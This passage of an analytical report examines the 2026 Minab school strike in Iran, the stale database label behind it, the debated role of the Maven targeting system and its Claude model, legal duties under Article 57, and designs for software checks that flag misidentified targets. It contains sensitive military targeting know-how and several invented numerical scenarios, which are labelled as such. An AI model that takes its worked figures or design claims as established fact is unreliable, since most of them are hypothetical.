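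Arguing against the AI's recommendation showed promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. This usually did not make the task feel much more demanding, and participants thought more highly of the versions that conversed with them. For strike cells, this evidence applies best where software has nominated or labelled the target. It applies less well to Kabul, where the group itself formed the mistaken belief.

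Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied the effect of rank in 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Every group worked both with and without an AI devil's advocate. Participants, especially the junior members, were more satisfied with the process and its outcome when the AI offered counterarguments. That could matter in a strike cell where a junior analyst has doubts about a colonel's target. But a group can be satisfied with a discussion that led it to the wrong answer.

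A model told to argue against every target will always produce an objection. In the invented batch of 1,000 targets, it would object to all 20 misidentifications and all 980 correct targets, so its objections would not help distinguish the two. The strike cell would soon start skimming them. A better design would let the model object only when it could cite a specific document, image or missing record, and would require it to report when it found nothing.

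### Dividing the work between people and software

A human checker can investigate. In Kabul, for example, a red-team member could have asked an analyst exactly how the intelligence linked the compound to ISIS-K. People can also recognise an explanation that isn't in any database, and a determined officer can take an objection to a higher commander. But the officer may worry that objecting will hurt their career, and they usually first hear about the target from the people who proposed it.

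Software's main advantage over a red team is capacity. It can compare every target with every record, and it can apply the same test to the last target of a night shift as to the first. If Central Command's original 16 civilian-harm staff had each worked 12 hours on the day US forces struck their first 1,000 targets in Iran, they could have given each target about 11.5 minutes. The one person left, working the same hours, could have given each 43 seconds. Some of the checking could have happened before the war, but one person could not have studied every target closely.

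Software could select the targets that people examine. The hypothetical checking aid described earlier flagged 113 targets in a batch of 1,000. Sixteen people working 12 hours could spend about 100 minutes on each flag, long enough to make some calls and look through old images. One person would have about six minutes. Even the full team would not recheck the five misidentified targets that the aid had missed, unless they also examined some targets without flags.

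## The Minab school strike of February 2026

The Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan, was among the first places US forces hit in their war with Iran. The strike cell in Kabul had eight hours to study a moving car, whereas the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years. For most of that time, US intelligence agencies had information showing that it was no longer military.

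### The strike and the death toll

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, while the school was in session. A missile hit the school about an hour later, at around 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and US forces were attacking the base at the same time.

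The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire at targets on land. Just Security counts three hits on the compound. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room. Just Security wants investigators to establish whether anyone checked what the first missile had hit before firing the others.

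Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 180. Iranian state media gave figures between 165 and 180 in the first days, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. By July, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, reported at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. A Bloomberg investigation in September reported more than 150 dead, including 123 children, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026).

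### How a school kept a military label

The school building had once belonged to the base. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the conversion to a school also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, and added a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls.

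The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, kept labelling the building as part of the base. According to news reports on a preliminary military inquiry, officers at US Central Command used this label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

The DIA keeps such labels in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes MIDB as a 1980s product that still depends heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

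In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

A former DIA analyst described the wider problem in a Sky documentary, which Woodcock and Dorsey summarise. Internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but the analyst said that records went unreviewed for longer. The analyst also said that the agency had fully developed very few of the hundreds of thousands of potential Iranian targets it had on file, and that its leaders considered this level of upkeep acceptable. This is one person's testimony, though it is consistent with the Los Angeles Times's account of target data in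 Syria that was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. An earlier US instruction on collateral damage called for images no more than 90 days old. But the images' age can't be the whole explanation, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, says a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Either nobody compared the images with the label, or somebody did and missed what they showed.

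The error does not fit neatly into CNA's categories. The closest match in CNA's report is its example of a warehouse that becomes a religious centre. The error resembles a misassociation because planners attached information about a real base to a school, but that information had once been true of the building. It was not a misperception, because nobody misread anyone's behaviour.

### Reviews that needed a doubt to start them

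Several further checks were possible, but most depended on somebody already suspecting a problem. Target vetting, a review by outside intelligence agencies, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it asked for vetting is unclear. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

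*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, cites former officers who said that people would have reviewed the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have sent the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody Albergotti spoke to knew whether this happened at Minab.

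A third check involved the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that intelligence officers are expected to consult the agency's data when the DIA's information is out of date. Someone first has to notice that it is out of date. The military lawyers had the same difficulty, because their review of the file would have applied the law to a naval facility. Erfan reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site either. Central Command had one such official left.

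A checking aid would be most useful here if it ran on every target by default. Pixel-by-pixel comparison takes no more computing when nobody doubts what the building is.

### A warning that never arrived, and others that did

The Kabul cell lacked the aid organisation's address, but in the Minab case one part of the US intelligence system had held a correct identification of the site for nearly seven years. A checking aid that could read only MIDB would have found a consistent record of a naval facility and raised no flag. With access to the analyst's tool as well, it could have matched the two entries by location and shown the planners the note. This would have required a connection between the two databases and a rule for sending any disagreement between them to a person, but no machine learning.

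According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that senior commanders ignored other warnings in US databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. Officials told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike on the school.

This may be consistent with the Los Angeles Times report, because the two reports may concern different warnings. The analyst's note was about changes at one site. A notice that a record is old could apply to thousands of Iranian targets, and a commander who held back all of them would have had few left to strike. An aid that only flagged old records would probably have met the same response. It would have had a better chance if it had responded to an old record by searching for specific evidence and sending the commander what it found.

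### The dispute over AI's part

Many people blamed AI in the days after the strike. Maven, the targeting system described earlier, was in use in Iran and had Anthropic's language model Claude built in. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, who they said had missed changes in satellite images and had either not found public information about the school or not put it in the database. They described the Minab compound as a planned target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials also told reporters that an AI error was unlikely. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible for software with current images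 and internet access, but software that summarised the existing file would have repeated the label.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, put more of the blame on how people used AI. Vedomosti lists its main findings as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, adds that Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, which it did not do.

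Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for such deficiencies. Erfan's summary does not say that Maven proposed the school as a target, and the old label could have put the school on a target list without Maven.

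The March and September accounts are compatible. People left a false label in a database, and others later assumed that software would catch it. The second mistake matters more for the design of checking aids. If Bloomberg's account is right, some staff at Central Command relied on a check that Maven was not performing. An aid should list, for each target, which comparisons it ran and which it could not, so that staff don't mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

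Legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but they argue that it turned old data into strikes faster than people could verify them. They value "friction" in the process because it gives people a chance to doubt. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" the error by making an old label look like a confident analytical judgment.

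The pace of the campaign was high, but reports disagree on the figures. Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, while Woodcock and Dorsey give about 5,000 in 96 hours. It is uncertain how much a slower campaign would have helped this school, because more time helps only if someone uses it to consult a source that contradicts the file. Reviewers had already looked at the building several times, presumably in some cases without wartime pressure, and had not corrected the label. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that bad databases could cause such errors long before Maven.

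### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these questions. An officer from outside Central Command began an independent investigation in March and submitted findings in April, according to CNN. An official said the delay since then was needed to examine mistakes going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not published it as of the latest coverage.

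By early July Central Command had also not ordered the usual full review, in which DIA analysts examine all the intelligence around a strike. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut President Trump's claims about an earlier attack on Iran. Sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. Other entries in the same database may contain the same kind of error.

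### What a simple comparison would have shown

Journalists could identify the school from public information alone. A Reuters investigation, republished by Aaj News as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026), found that the school had a website and had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of the children. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. The school's play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic cross-check with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

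The table applies that idea and four others to the school.

| Comparison | Likely result at Minab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target coordinates with public maps and listings | Flag: a school at this location | Public entries can be wrong, missing or planted |
| Target record with other intelligence databases | Flag: the analyst's note of 2019 | Needs links that did not exist |
| Date of the images with a maximum age | Flag: images seven years old | Many other targets would get the same flag |
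| Image from before 2013 with any image after 2016 | Flag: new wall, entrances and sports field | Somebody has to choose an early enough image |
| Image from 2019 with one from 2026 | Probably no flag for the school | The conversion came before the first image |

The last two rows concern the same software with different starting images. CNA's alert starts from the images used for the damage estimate. If those images dated from 2019, the alert would probably have found little change at the school. The software should start from the image that analysts based the label on, however old it is.

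Newer images would have made the difference for a nearby clinic. OPB reports that a seven-second video from an Iranian news agency shows a missile hitting a building, probably a health clinic, within the base's former perimeter. Newswav reports that a wall separated a nearby clinic, perhaps the same one, from the base between 2022 and 2024. Comparing a 2019 image with one from 2026 could have revealed that wall, which no 2019 image could have shown alone.

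The public-map check is the simplest of the five, and people could have done it by hand. At an assumed five minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or a week's work for two people. Checking the whole database would require software. If it held 200,000 potential targets, an invented figure in line with the analyst's "hundreds of thousands", one person would need about eight years to check them all, and somebody would have to recheck them as places changed.

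The number of false alarms would depend on how the software defined a match. The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so a program that flagged every target with a school within 200 metres would also have flagged lawful targets on the base. The same would happen wherever soldiers' families live near barracks. Comparing the missile's aim point with the outline of each listed building would be more precise. A warning that the aim point lies inside a school is also much harder to dismiss than a warning that a school is nearby.

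The opponent could also exploit the check by listing an ammunition store as a school. At Minab, the listing matched years of photographs and a playground visible from space, a combination that would be difficult to fake. If the only evidence were a recent listing, the right response would be to ask for a new satellite image rather than drop the target.

### The duty to verify

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects, and must take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats these rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. A related provision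 requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school or other building normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use.

"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances of the attack. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this depends on the information, the time for verification and the technical means available. According to Just Security, the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with that standard because the target was a fixed building, the data were years out of date, and the conversion was visible in unclassified images. On this view, the failure to verify itself broke the law, separately from the attack on a civilian object.

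Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, points out that states must also protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, and argues that Iran should not have put a school beside a military compound. That criticism is fair, but the attacker still has to verify its target.

### When an available check becomes a required one

No treaty lists the checks that an attacker must run, and what is feasible depends on the equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the report, commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and ensure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets properly. If a strike cell has a program that can compare a target with public maps in seconds, its commander will struggle to argue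 that using it was infeasible. The same article cites the legal scholar Milanovic's argument that if journalists could identify the school from open sources, the military could have done so.

This reasoning has limits. Troops under fire may have no time for even a quick check. A program that raises mostly false alarms could take analysts away from better ways of verifying a target, so a program is not a feasible precaution just because it exists. Völkerrechtsblog adds that commanders who rely on AI must also assess whether the system is reliable. They could not do this for most of CNA's proposed alerts, because nobody has published error rates. But for a planned strike on a fixed building, searching public maps takes so little time and effort that the existing duty very probably requires it, with or without an AI system.

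If a planner's legal duty grows with the tools available, a state could be discouraged from buying them, because a planner without the software cannot break the law by failing to use it. Margulies argues that the state itself must make systemic efforts to spare civilians. This partly addresses the problem but leaves the state wide discretion over what to buy.

Woodcock and Dorsey, however, worry that if striking hundreds of targets a day becomes normal, lawyers may come to judge what is "feasible" by that pace. A check that every earlier campaign had time for could then begin to look impractical. Automating the check weakens this excuse for skipping it only if people also have time to act on what it flags.

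### Responsibility after an ignored flag

Just Security explains that international law requires the target to actually be military, while the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed it was. A war crime generally requires more than an unlawful strike. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and Just Security concludes that an error from an old database falls well short of that if nobody involved knew the building was a school.

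Amnesty International (2026) argued that in some circumstances the strike would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack, which states must investigate as a war crime. Erfan reports a UN finding that the strike probably met the legal definition of a war crime. The dispute is partly about whether recklessness, meaning the conscious acceptance of an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime.

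A flag affects all of these questions because it changes what people knew. Just Security considers it unlikely that commanders could be liable for their subordinates' crimes at Minab unless somebody had specifically warned them that the label was wrong. A flag that reached a commander with photographs of the playground would be such a warning, but the analyst's 2019 note was not, because it never left the analyst's tool. The general warnings that CNN describes fall in between. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that doubts raised inside the agencies suggest commanders should have known of the risk, but "should have known" is a weaker basis for prosecution than proof that they knew.

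A charge under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice is more realistic. Service members commit an offence under this article if they have a duty, know or should know of it, and fail to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. If orders required a strike cell to investigate every flag, an officer who dismissed one without reading it could face this charge even if the target turned out to be military.

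An override alone does not prove wrongdoing. In the invented batch of 1,000 targets, about seven flags in eight were false alarms. An officer who opens a flag, obtains a new image and records why the identification still stands may have acted reasonably, even if the strike later proves to be a mistake. An officer who overrides every flag because most are false alarms knowingly accepts about a 13 per cent chance each time of attacking civilians or a civilian object. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need a log of what the flag displayed, who saw it and what they did next.

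The same log would give officers a reason to fear the software. Some might postpone a doubtful strike, as the flag intends, while others might press for a higher threshold so that fewer flags were recorded. Officers might also cite the absence of a flag as evidence that they had acted in good faith. That defence would be weak at Minab, because Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding faulty intelligence, and Just Security argues that commanders cannot delegate to an algorithm their legal duty to verify a target.

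## Checks built into the Maven targeting system

Eight months before a missile hit the school in Minab, Palantir, the company behind Maven, was demonstrating software that searches for schools around a proposed target. After the strike, the US military and Palantir added functions to Maven that look for faulty intelligence about the target. Together, these are the closest thing to a checking aid in regular military use, but there is little evidence of how well they work.

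### A search around the target

Palantir calls the first tool the Collateral Concern Check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration of it at a technology fair in Washington in June 2025. The software draws a circle around the proposed target and searches data sets for places inside it where civilians might gather, such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always searches the no-strike list. The user chooses the other data sets, the radius of the circle and the number of times the check runs between nomination and attack.

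Most of the reviews before Minab depended on somebody already suspecting a problem, but a commander can make this check compulsory.

The no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add newer information. Its engineer Arnav Jagasia told the magazine that much of the information about civilians is in PDFs, photographs, videos and social media posts from journalists and aid workers. Staff cannot read it all in the time they have. An optional AI function in Target Workbench, Palantir's application for targeting staff, scans such material for signs of civilians. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and later collateral concern checks can include the confirmed ones. According to Palantir (2023), staff also use Target Workbench to set a target's location and attach photographs and documents to its record.

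Palantir also suggests using the locations of mobile phones. These could show that people are using a supposedly empty building, but not who they are. A primary school might produce only a few signals, because young children often don't carry phones.

### A school on no list

The search can miss a change in a building's use. In a hypothetical case, an armed group's office closed three years ago and a primary school moved into the building, but the target record still describes an office. Planners set a radius of 300 metres and choose three data sets: the no-strike list, an aid organisation's list of clinics and a commercial map. The software measures the distance from the target to each entry.

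| Site | Listed in | Distance from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Aid organisation's list | 140 metres | Flag |
| Mosque | No-strike list | 260 metres | Flag |
| Secondary school | Commercial map | 410 metres | No flag |
| Primary school in the target building | Nothing | 0 metres | No flag |

The planners choose a smaller bomb to protect the clinic and the mosque, but the building they aim at and hit is the primary school. Because the file records that they found two concerns and dealt with both, the strike looks more careful on paper than it would have without the check.

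Doubling the search radius to 600 metres would return roughly four times as many sites if they were evenly spread, but the primary school would still not be among them. A search at the original 300 metres would also miss the school if the list placed it 350 metres from its true position. The databases that failed to prevent the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also had the wrong location for the building.

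If a list did show the school in the right place, the software would return a distance of about zero. Unlike a clinic 140 metres away, a match at the aim point casts doubt on what the target is, and using a smaller bomb would not resolve that doubt. An aid that listed both as collateral concerns could encourage planners to treat them alike, so it should flag a match at the aim point separately and more prominently.

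The AI detections might reveal the school even though the lists missed it. On a school morning, the software could mark 40 people in the yard. But a user who believes that the building is an armed group's office might assume the people are recruits and reject the detections. Even a user who confirmed the detections might conclude only that civilians were near a military target and move the strike to the night, when the children would be safe but the school would still be destroyed.

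### The changes after Minab

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of that report, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies. It also helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.

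Two of the changes concern the information and procedures around the software. The military added more open-source intelligence (information from public sources) to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity near targets. It also tightened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

These functions are closer to a misidentification check than the Collateral Concern Check is, because they test the description of the target as well as its surroundings. The summary does not explain how the software recognises an anomaly. The software might apply simple rules, such as a maximum age for images, or use a language model to compare documents.

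For an error like Minab, the extra open-source intelligence is probably the most useful change, because it does not come from the military's target database and can contradict it.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes. "Select" presumably refers to the final decision, because Maven's language model reportedly suggested targets in Iran. According to Air Force Times, the model also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Maven therefore now helps justify targets and also checks for reasons to doubt them.

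Someone still has to investigate what the system finds. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting work, according to The Decoder.

### Records that Maven cannot correct

The most important limit Bloomberg reported is that Maven cannot independently correct outdated entries in the military's official intelligence databases. If the new functions flag a building, an analyst confirms that it is a school, and the strike cell removes it as a target, the official database will still describe a naval facility until the agency responsible changes the entry. Another command, or planners using different software, could take the same false target from the database a year later.

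The correction would then be in one system and the error in another, as happened with the analyst's note about the Minab school. A better aid does not solve this problem if its findings don't reach the system that contains the error.

If Maven could rewrite the databases on its own, a mistaken correction would spread to everybody who relies on them, and an armed group could erase a real ammunition store from the records by faking a school listing. A safer arrangement would send the Defense Intelligence Agency a correction request for each confirmed error. Until the agency responded, every system that used the entry would mark it as disputed. This would require links between systems, which the military has been slow to build.

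Palantir says that Target Workbench restricts data by the user's role and the material's classification. If a check searches only what its user may see, it will not flag a contradicting document in a more restricted file. It could at least warn the user that it had not searched everything.

### What the published figures measure

The summary of Bloomberg's report gives no error rates for the new functions, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives none for the Collateral Concern Check. It says some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

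The existing accuracy figures are for other tasks. Air Force Times cites older results in which Maven's software recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Current software is likely to be more accurate. The results also measure how well the software recognises objects in images, and a system could recognise every truck in a picture without detecting that a naval building had become a school.

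Evidence from Somalia concerns Maven as a whole. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate there. The investigation used Airwars records for the two years before and after the military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers.

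| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. That increase may have had little to do with AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. Shabibi acknowledges such factors and says that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures count against claims that Maven made strikes safer, but they are weak evidence that it made them more dangerous. The version of Maven used in Somalia also predates the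 checks described here by years.

Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who co-wrote the 2022 proposal, thinks this lack of assessment matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that without studying the effects of operations that involve AI, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

Developers could test the new functions in peacetime. They could collect several hundred examples of buildings whose use had changed, give Maven only the old description of each as the target record, and count how many it flagged. They would need to include genuine military buildings to measure false alarms. They should also report results separately for cases with and without evidence of the change in Maven's other data, because a single average would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

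### Two checks on the same data

Suppose a new aid checks the invented batch of 1,000 targets, 20 of them misidentified, and catches 80 per cent of the errors that its data could reveal. If its data could reveal all 20, it would catch 16. But if 12 of the errors came from stale records that the aid shares with the nominating software, its data would contain nothing to contradict them. The aid could then detect only the other eight errors and would catch about six of them.

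The table compares four versions of the aid.

| Aid | Errors its data could reveal | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent detection, independent data | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 80 per cent detection, shared stale records | 8 | About 6 | About 14 |
| Perfect detection, shared stale records | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 80 per cent detection, with a new source that exposes half the stale records | 14 | About 11 | About 9 |

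Adding the new source would prevent about five misidentifications, while making the software perfect would prevent fewer than two more. For a batch like this one, spending on a current list of schools would do more good than spending on a better detector.

A developer could also truthfully advertise the aid in the second row as 80 per cent effective if the test included only errors that its data could reveal. The aid catches about 30 per cent of all the errors in the batch. If it also wrongly flags one in ten correct targets, 896 targets remain unflagged, of which about 14, or 1.6 per cent, are misidentified. That is only slightly lower than the 2 per cent for the whole batch, so a strike cell should not be much reassured when a target isn't flagged.

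Repeating a check does not solve this. A commander who required three Collateral Concern Checks with the same settings and unchanged lists would get the same result three times. Two aids that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss only 4 per cent, or about one of the 20, if their misses were independent, but at least 12 if both relied on the same stale records.

It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. If one database copied its entries from another, the match between them doesn't confirm the information. Similarly, a language model that has just drafted the justification for a strike may have the same gaps in its information when a user asks it to find problems. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of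 combining intelligence.

### Inside the targeting system or outside it

The strongest practical reason to build checks into Maven is that it already has the data and the users. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Another Pentagon official recalled moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS, which quotes both, estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command uses it and that the Pentagon has decided to give it stable long-term funding.

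A check in Maven could therefore reach most strike cells through a software update. A separate product would need its own budget, security approval and training, as well as a customer who wanted it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries still rarely ask for such features. Palantir now has a commercial reason to offer them, because civilian protection has become part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

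A check built into Maven is also faster to use than a separate program. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a strike cell had to leave Maven and wait ten minutes for another program, it would be tempted to skip the check whenever it was busy.

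The case for separation rests on who controls the check as well as on the shared records. Users choose the radius and the data sets, so a unit that finds the flags inconvenient can reduce them by setting a smaller radius or removing a data set. If Palantir tested the checks, it would be judging its own product. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm, although Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

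Requiring a person to approve each strike does not add an independent check if that person sees only what Maven displays. Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Minab case supports both independent checks and checks built into the targeting system, because the evidence that could have corrected the false label was independent of the target database but never reached the planners. The evidence and the control of the settings need to be separate, but the warning should appear where the strike cell is already working.

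CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which Maven took in detections from another company's AI system and let users question and analyse them. An outside team could maintain a checking aid with its own maps, civilian records and image models, and send its flags to Maven in the same way. An office that does not order strikes could set the minimum radius and the required data sets, and commanders could add to these requirements but not reduce them.

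A check from an outside team would cost more than a built-in one, and the team would need access to classified targets. It would still depend on Palantir to display the flags properly, but it would be less vulnerable to changes in Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the developer of Maven's language model Claude, a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. The label required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, though Anthropic challenged it in court. Any check that relied on Claude would need retesting with the replacement model, which could make different mistakes.

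### Whether the checks suit a large war

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomes tools like Palantir's for small wars. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in the 2015 campaign against ISIS in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target. He blamed rules that, for some targets, required certainty that no civilians would be harmed. A quick check might give commanders the confidence to approve strikes sooner.

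Deptula objects to using the tools in a war with a country such as China, where he considers them "just not applicable." US forces might then have thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, compared with a handful of sorties a day in the counterterrorism wars. He also expects fewer civilians near the targets, such as an invasion fleet crossing to Taiwan or the commander of China's rocket forces in a deep bunker.

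A defence official who spoke to the magazine anonymously answered that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians", and that even small reductions in the harm would be worth considering. The official added that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course and into civilians. Checking the target's identity would not prevent that danger.

Deptula is right about the ships, because a landing craft in the Taiwan Strait needs little checking against a list of schools. His argument is weaker for targets on land. He also mentions cutting lines of communication, which could mean attacking railways, bridges and telephone exchanges that civilians use or live beside. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan was meant to apply to large wars as well as counterterrorism.

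The war in Iran has since provided a case between his two extremes. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The targets included the school in Minab, a fixed building that planners could have checked before the war began, so a fast campaign does not have to rush the check of every target.

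The pace can make checks more important as a war goes on. O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A force that runs out of well-studied targets but keeps up its pace has to find new ones quickly, and a larger share of those may be mistakes. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict pointed to Gaza, where a Washington Post investigation found that Israel used AI to generate targets after exhausting a list compiled over years. Israel's armed forces say that human analysts make the final decisions and that their decisions comply with the law.

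A faster check can increase total harm if it leads to more strikes. If a check cuts the rate of misidentification from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the time it saves lets a force attack 3,000 targets instead of 1,000, the number of misidentified targets rises from 20 to 30.

The number of people available to investigate flags would limit a check in a war of the size Deptula describes. If software examined 10,000 targets a day and flagged one in ten, staff would have 1,000 flags to resolve. At half an hour each, this would take about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. Exempting ships at sea and similar targets would leave more time for buildings in towns.

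## Experiments on whether people heed a machine's advice about targets

A flag can prevent an attack on civilians only if the strike cell acts on it. The Kabul and Minab strikes give little evidence of how often a cell would do so, because no aid gave the people deciding a specific warning about the target in either case. Psychologists have studied a similar question in the laboratory for about 25 years. They show people a possible target along with a machine's identification of it, and count how often people follow the machine.

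### Aids against friendly fire

The older experiments concern equipment meant to stop soldiers from shooting at their own side. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time.

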